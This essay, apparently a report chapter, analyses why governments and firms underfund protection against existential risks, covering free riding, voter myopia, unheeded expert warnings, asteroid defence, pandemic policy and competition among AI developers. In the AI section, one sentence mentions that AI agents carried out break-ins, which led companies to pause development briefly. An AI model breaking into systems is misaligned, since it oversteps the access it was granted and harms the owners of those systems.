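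Suppose a measure against a global danger costs $10 billion and is worth $100 billion to the world. A country that would receive 5 per cent of the benefit gains $5 billion, half of what the measure costs, so it declines to pay for it alone. If the world consists of twenty such countries, none pays, even though splitting the cost equally would give each a $5 billion benefit for $500 million.

Economists call it free riding when each country hopes to enjoy protection while others pay for it. Companies can't easily provide that protection instead, because a company that deflected a giant asteroid would save everyone, including people who had refused to pay.

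The problem shrinks when one country's share of the benefit is large. In this example, any country that receives more than 10 per cent of the benefit would gain by paying the whole bill. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, and if it received a quarter of the benefit, it would get $25 billion in benefits for $10 billion in spending. Shulman and Thornley estimate that their package of prevention measures is worth more to Americans alone than it costs. If they are right, free riding between countries can't explain why the United States hasn't funded it.

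The problem is worse when much of the benefit goes to future people. If $60 billion of the $100 billion went to people not yet born, the present citizens of a country with 5 per cent of the benefit would gain only $2 billion. A country would need more than a quarter of the total benefit for its present citizens to gain more than they pay. In the Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh points out that future people cannot vote, bargain, buy insurance, sue for damages or compensate anyone for protecting them.

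Governments can borrow to fund protection and leave future people to repay part of the debt. That is reasonable when the protection mostly benefits future people, but present voters still decide what to borrow for, and they may prefer something they will enjoy themselves. Borrowing is also less useful when the main cost of safety is giving up a profitable technology.

### One effort, everyone's effort or the weakest

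How much free riding matters depends on how countries' contributions combine. The economist Scott Barrett distinguishes three cases in his *Resources* essay *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, written after the 2007 climate talks in Bali.

Asteroid defence needs a single best effort, because one successful mission would save the world. Barrett imagines an asteroid that will hit the Earth in 25 years and almost certainly kill everyone. He is confident that somebody would pay for a mission to stop it, because even a country acting alone would gain far more than it spent.

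That is convincing for an asteroid with a known date of arrival, but less so for the years of searching needed to find one. Countries may also wait for each other to act. Suppose any one of five countries could pay $10 billion for a measure that would benefit each of them by $20 billion. Each would rather pay than go without, but would prefer another country to pay. If they can't communicate, and each is just likely enough to pay that the others are indifferent between paying and waiting, there is a 42 per cent chance that nobody pays. With only two such countries, the chance is 25 per cent. Real governments can talk and can see whether anyone is building a rocket, so their waiting is more likely to delay protection than to end in disaster.

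The success of climate policy depends on countries' combined efforts. When Barrett wrote, the two largest emitters, the United States and China, were each responsible for no more than a quarter of the problem, so neither could solve it alone. Suppose twenty countries share the benefits of cutting emissions equally, and every $1 billion spent is worth $10 billion to the world. A country that spends $1 billion alone gets back only $500 million, but if all twenty spend that much, each gets back $10 billion. Every country therefore has reason to want an agreement and also to break it. Canada had joined the Kyoto Protocol, an early climate treaty, yet its emissions were more than 30 per cent above its limit.

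Disease eradication can fail if a single country doesn't do its part. The last natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the disease might have survived if health workers there had failed to isolate the patient and vaccinate his contacts. If each of 192 countries has a 99 per cent chance of doing its part, there is only about a 15 per cent chance that all of them will. Raising each country's chance to 99.9 per cent raises the overall chance to about 83 per cent.

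Free riding is less of a danger in this case, because every country benefits from doing its part if the others do theirs. But some countries can't do their part, and rich countries have a selfish reason to help them. When smallpox ended, for example, rich countries could stop using a costly and sometimes dangerous vaccine. But Somalia's government collapsed in 1991, and Barrett thinks a smallpox eradication campaign that began today might well fail.

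Many human-made existential risks resemble smallpox more than asteroids. A virus could escape from the world's most careless laboratory, however strict the rules are elsewhere. A laboratory also doesn't have to be large or rich to do dangerous work. Leigh describes researchers who made horsepox, a close relative of smallpox, from DNA fragments they had ordered, in about six months and for about $100,000.

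An invention can sometimes turn a weakest-link problem into one that needs only a single successful effort. If one country developed a cheap vaccine that worked against a whole family of viruses, an accident at a careless laboratory elsewhere would do much less harm. Governments that doubt they can supervise every laboratory have a reason to invest in such inventions, though for some dangers no such invention may be possible.

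### What voters reward

Voters may give politicians too little credit for prevention. This could explain why a country neglects measures that would benefit its own citizens, which free riding doesn't explain.

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) tested this with American data. It combined records of federal spending, estimates of damage from floods, storms and other natural disasters, and the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in more than 3,000 counties. It divided the spending into relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost their crops, and preparedness, such as flood defences and earthquake plans.

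They then estimated how a county's vote for the president's party changed with each kind of spending over the three years before an election. They compared each county with itself at other elections, so that lasting differences between counties wouldn't distort the result. The estimates also adjust for national swings, the amount of damage and how the county voted last time.

An increase in disaster relief spending from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points in the vote for the president's party. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each additional vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Preparedness spending had no measurable effect on votes, even when projects began and ended within one presidential term, so the reason is probably not that a later president gets the credit.

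The table shows what the federal government spent per person during the three years before each election, in 2008 prices.

| Election | Relief | Preparedness |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | $5.00 | $1.41 |
| 1992 | $7.20 | $1.02 |
| 1996 | $37.42 | $1.22 |
| 2000 | $34.50 | $1.75 |
| 2004 | $68.18 | $3.55 |

Most of the 2004 figure for preparedness is grants to fire departments, which grew rapidly after the terrorist attacks of September 2001. Without the grants, the figure falls to $0.53. So governments sometimes pay for preparedness, at least after a shocking event.

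Healy and Malhotra estimated that a 1 per cent increase in preparedness over two presidential terms reduced damage in the next term by about 0.105 per cent. Damage averaged $47 billion per term, so the reduction was worth $49.4 million. The extra preparedness cost $6.7 million, which gives a return of $7.37 per dollar. Some measures, such as flood walls, also keep working after that term. Including these later benefits, and allowing for wear and for what the money could have earned elsewhere, they estimated the total return at about $15 per dollar.

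This is an average, and Healy and Malhotra accept that the next dollar would do less good if the government had already paid for the most urgent projects. The estimate is also imprecise. The 95 per cent range for the return within a single term runs from about $1.60 to $13 per dollar, though even the low end exceeds the amount spent.

Voters may not object to prevention itself. When Healy and Malhotra separated direct payments to individuals from shared benefits such as clearing debris, only the direct payments won votes. People may simply like receiving money from the government, and preparedness spending seldom gives them any. Too few preparedness payments went to individuals for the data to show whether voters would reward those too. A government could try to make prevention more popular by paying households to strengthen their roofs or by posting everyone a good mask.

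### Success that looks like nothing

Leigh, an elected politician himself, thinks politicians gain little from prevention because its benefits are uncertain and often invisible. If a government tightens control over the genetic sequences of dangerous viruses, success means that nothing dramatic happens, whereas a government responding to a crisis can show voters what it is doing. Leigh adds that even altruistic politicians face pressure to work on problems that are immediate, local and visible.

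Suppose a programme halves the yearly chance of a severe pandemic from 2 to 1 per cent. Over a four-year term, it raises a government's chance of avoiding a pandemic from 92 to 96 per cent. Of a hundred governments that paid for the programme, about ninety-two would have avoided a pandemic anyway. About four would have prevented one but could not prove it. The remaining four would have a pandemic despite the programme, and their voters might conclude that it was useless.

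Leigh wants governments to ask how a new technology affects the yearly risk of extinction, just as they ask how it affects jobs and growth. A published estimate could help voters judge a government even in a year without a disaster, but they would have to trust the experts who made it.

### When warnings carry no weight

People might have reason to ignore such experts even if the experts were honest and competent. The working paper *Cassandra's Curse* (Colo, 2022) models this problem, and *Communication Failure* (Colo and Pommey, 2026) presents a later version of the model.

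In the model, people choose how much to engage in an activity that benefits them but harms everybody, such as burning fuel. An expert knows how severe the harm is and can issue a warning that nobody else can check. Each person cares only about his own welfare, while the expert cares about everyone's equally. With n people, the expert therefore counts n times as much harm from each litre of fuel as the person who burns it does.

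Suppose five people think the severity of the harm to each of them is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 9, so they expect 5 on average. The expert would want each person to act as though his own harm were the group's total. In the mildest case, a severity of 1 for each, that total is 5, which is what each person already expects. In every worse case, the expert would want them to be more worried than that. People realise that the expert would want to alarm them whatever the truth was, so they learn nothing from the alarm.

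Under mild assumptions, Colo and Pommey prove that no warning can convey any information if

average severity people expect ≤ n × lowest severity they think possible.

This condition is easier to meet when there are more contributors. But it can never hold if the lowest possible severity is zero, and many people think that a particular existential risk might be imaginary. Even then, a weaker version of the problem would remain. Suppose severity could be anything from 0 to 10 and there are 100 contributors. The expert might be able to say credibly whether severity is above or below some line, but the model implies that the line can't be higher than 10/100, or 0.1. The expert would then give the same warning for a severity of 0.2 as for a severity of 10.

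The model leaves out the ways real experts can earn trust. They can publish their data, other scientists can try to prove them wrong, and experts who exaggerate may lose their reputations. The public surveys by Coleman and colleagues also count against the idea that people ignore warnings completely, since most participants thought extinction was a real possibility. The weaker version fits those surveys better, because people could accept that a danger exists and still doubt anyone who says it is much worse than other dangers.

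If Colo and Pommey are right, experts may do better by warning a few governments or companies whose decisions matter most than by warning billions of people. They may also find it easier to warn people about dangers that nobody contributes to. An astronomer who announces that an asteroid is approaching isn't asking people to change their behavior, and other astronomers can check the orbit.

### Asteroids: prevention without a disaster

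No asteroid has destroyed a city in recorded history, yet governments have spent decades preparing for one. In 1994 astronomers saw what an impact could do when fragments of a comet hit Jupiter and left dark marks as large as the Earth. In 1998 NASA adopted the goal of finding 90 per cent of near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across, and astronomers have since found more than 95 per cent. Smaller asteroids are harder to see, and by 2025 astronomers had found fewer than half of those at least 140 metres across.

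NASA has also tested a way to deflect asteroids. On 26 September 2022, its DART spacecraft crashed into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one and posed no threat to the Earth. According to the Czech broadcaster ČT24's *Zkouška planetární obrany zanechala v asteroidu kráter jako stadion*, the crash shortened Dimorphos's orbit by 33 minutes, far more than models had predicted. The European Space Agency's Hera spacecraft, sent to find out why, reached the pair in October 2026 and found Dimorphos tumbling chaotically, with hundreds of boulders orbiting nearby. The Planetary Society's *The reveal* (2026) describes a crater that appears to stretch across almost all of the visible face.

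The asteroid 2024 YR4, which a telescope network discovered just after Christmas 2024, tested the warning system. It was about 60 metres across, large enough to devastate a city. Scientific American's *Notorious asteroid 2024 YR4 won't crash into the moon after all* reports that the chance of an impact in 2032 rose from 1 per cent to a peak of 3.1 per cent in February 2025. The International Asteroid Warning Network, which links observatories around the world, issued its first threat notice. Further observations then ruled out an impact on Earth.

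In such cases, the estimated chance of impact often rises and then falls. Early observations leave a wide band of places where the asteroid might pass, and the Earth fills a small part of it. As more observations narrow the band, the Earth at first fills a larger share of it, but usually ends up outside it.

Asteroid 2024 YR4 still had a 4 per cent chance of hitting the Moon and sending debris towards satellites. In February 2026, European and American teams used the James Webb Space Telescope to measure its orbit again and found that it would miss the Moon by more than 20,000 kilometres (ESA, *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon*, 2026).

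Funding for planetary defence has held up even when NASA's other research was under threat. NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) proposed cutting planetary science by almost a third but increasing planetary defence from $296.7 million to $304.2 million, which is less than a dollar per American. Most of the money was for NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will search for dangerous asteroids. The White House asked for $266.3 million for the telescope, and Congress provided $300 million, according to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*.

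The White House proposed cutting NASA's science spending by 46 per cent for 2027. In *The FY 2027 NASA budget request*, Dreier (2026) compares the cut to an extinction event. The American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2026) reported in May that a House of Representatives committee had instead backed $283.7 million for the NEO Surveyor telescope to keep its launch on schedule. NASA was still assembling the telescope in October (NASA, 2026).

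Asteroid defence had several advantages. One country could do most of the work, at a cost too small for many voters to notice. Scientists could estimate the danger from craters and orbits, and engineers could practise on a harmless asteroid. The work also appealed to researchers who wanted to study asteroids for their own sake. Perhaps most importantly, nobody makes money from asteroid impacts, so no industry had a reason to oppose the programme.

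These conditions are much rarer for human-made dangers, which most estimates rate as greater risks, so one of governments' clearest successes has involved one of the smallest existential risks.

Governments have not yet faced the hardest decisions about asteroids. A real deflection mission could cost far more than a telescope, and it might fail partway, moving the point of impact from one country to another. Countries that cooperated easily on searching the sky might find it harder to agree on who should take that risk.

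### Pandemics: a disaster without enough prevention

Unlike asteroids, pandemics have caused a recent and memorable disaster. COVID-19 killed millions of people, and voters everywhere lived through it. If governments neglect prevention mainly because nobody has seen the danger, they should have prepared much better for pandemics afterwards.

Governments have made some progress. In May 2025, after more than three years of negotiations, World Health Organization (WHO) member states adopted a Pandemic Agreement, which commits countries that join it to better surveillance and fairer access to vaccines. Stronger international health regulations also took effect that September, although the United States had rejected them.

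But the negotiators left the most contested part of the agreement for a later annex. Under the proposal, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and participating drug companies would give the WHO a portion of the vaccines, treatments and tests they produced. Governments couldn't sign the agreement until they had settled the annex, and sixty of them would then have to ratify it before it took effect.

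Barrett's distinction helps explain why this bargain matters. Detecting an outbreak early depends on the country where it starts, which may be poor and may expect travel bans if it reports the outbreak. Developing a vaccine requires one excellent laboratory, probably in a rich country. The poor country can offer early warning and samples in exchange for vaccines, but it has to share the samples before it knows whether the vaccines will arrive.

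In 2022 governments set up the Pandemic Fund at the World Bank to help poorer countries prepare for pandemics. It initially attracted roughly $2 billion, while the WHO and the World Bank had estimated an international funding gap of about $10 billion a year. This shortfall is consistent with free riding, since a donor pays the full cost of the surveillance it funds abroad but receives only part of the benefit.

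The United States, previously the WHO's largest funder, left the organisation in January 2026. The WHO had already reduced its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth, to $4.2 billion. In August 2025 the American health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine development projects worth nearly $500 million. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., argued that these vaccines protect poorly against respiratory infections, a claim many scientists disputed.

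The contrast between relief and prevention is even greater for COVID-19 than in Healy and Malhotra's data. The American government spent more than $4 trillion on pandemic relief and recovery, including cheques to most households. That sum would pay for 125 years of prevention at $32 billion a year, the amount that Shulman and Thornley's argument from past pandemics could justify.

The cuts to vaccine research may reflect the distrust of health authorities that lockdowns and vaccine mandates left in many people. People can remember a disaster vividly and still blame the officials who tried to control it, and then the disaster makes prevention less popular. Free riding does not explain the cuts, because the research would have benefited Americans directly. The invisibility of prevention does not explain them either, because vaccines were among the most visible parts of the response to COVID-19.

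Leigh also suggests a less political reason. Outbreaks are episodic, so spending on preparedness is vulnerable whenever attention moves elsewhere. A fire service has fires to put out every week, but staff who prepare for pandemics may go years without an emergency, and a government that needs to save money will notice that they seem to have little to do. One remedy is to give them routine work between emergencies. For example, a laboratory that monitors wastewater for new viruses can also track influenza every winter.

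### When rivals keep going

Leigh argues that companies and states have strong incentives to develop powerful technologies, because these bring profit or strategic advantage. They have weaker incentives to develop safeguards, because much of the benefit goes to their rivals and to future generations. He therefore expects economies to produce too much dangerous capability relative to their defences.

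Competition can also prevent companies from slowing down when they would like to. Suppose two developers are considering a one-year pause.

- If both pause, each loses $5 billion in delayed sales, but the risk of catastrophe falls by 1 percentage point, which the owners of each company value at $10 billion. Each comes out $5 billion ahead.
- If only one pauses, it loses $40 billion in business to the other. The risk falls by only 0.1 points, worth $1 billion to each. The company that paused is $39 billion worse off, and its rival is $41 billion better off.

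Whatever the other company does, each does better by continuing, so both continue, although both would prefer a joint pause. They could solve the problem with an agreement, but only if breaking it cost a company more than the $36 billion it could gain by cheating. (The numbers are invented.)

AI developers have recently described their situation in similar terms. Anthropic had promised in its safety policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it changed the policy, and Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors.

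Continuing to build dangerous systems could be a sensible response to the danger or just a way to chase profits. If a careful company stops and careless ones continue, the world may end up with equally dangerous systems and less careful people in charge of them. But every company can make that argument, including the careless ones, and outsiders can't easily tell which would stop if the others did.

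*We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, a coordinated pace across the industry, and global cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to only the first without waiting for others. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the call and promised to match that commitment, according to ANI's report on the reactions (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

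Companies were therefore willing to take a fairly cheap measure alone but wanted others to join them in an expensive one, as the example predicts. The evaluators might also make a later agreement easier, because a company is more likely to slow down if it can check that its rivals are doing the same. An agreement among only some developers could still fail, since the others might overtake them.

A company can still pause alone despite competition, as OpenAI and Anthropic did after their agents' break-ins that summer. But those pauses lasted weeks, and each company had its own reputation and legal liability to consider, so they are weaker evidence that a company would stop for a year to prevent a possible catastrophe.

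### Neglect or weak evidence?

Low spending doesn't prove neglect, because a government might understand these dangers and decide that the evidence is too poor to justify spending more. In *Apocalypse Next*, published by the Institute of Economic Affairs, Davies argues that people who consider global catastrophes too unlikely to worry about underestimate the probabilities. He also disputes that preparing for them would take resources from more urgent problems, saying that preparation need not compete with other useful activity.

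Davies's claim about competing uses is too strong, because scientists who monitor viruses could be doing other work. He also accepts that someone can reasonably believe a risk is real and still spend nothing on it. His claim about probabilities is more convincing for some dangers than for others, because the quality of the estimates varies so much.

Weak evidence may explain why governments hesitate to act on AI risk, since both the size of the risk and the effect of safety spending are so uncertain. The success of asteroid defence fits this explanation, because governments paid for protection where scientists could measure the danger and test the remedy.

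This explanation works much less well for pandemics, where the record of past outbreaks is enough to justify better surveillance. Ordinary disasters are also a problem for it, because floods and storms are common and well understood, yet Healy and Malhotra found that the government underspent on preparing for them. Officials at the time didn't have the $15 estimate, but they could have made a similar one from past damage.

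A government held back by weak evidence would pay for better evidence, because research into a danger usually costs much less than protection against it. But evidence can remain weak for the same reasons that protection remains scarce. Information about a worldwide danger is itself a global public good, so a country that pays to find out how likely an engineered pandemic is can't stop others from using the answer. A company that studies the dangers of its own product may only help its critics.
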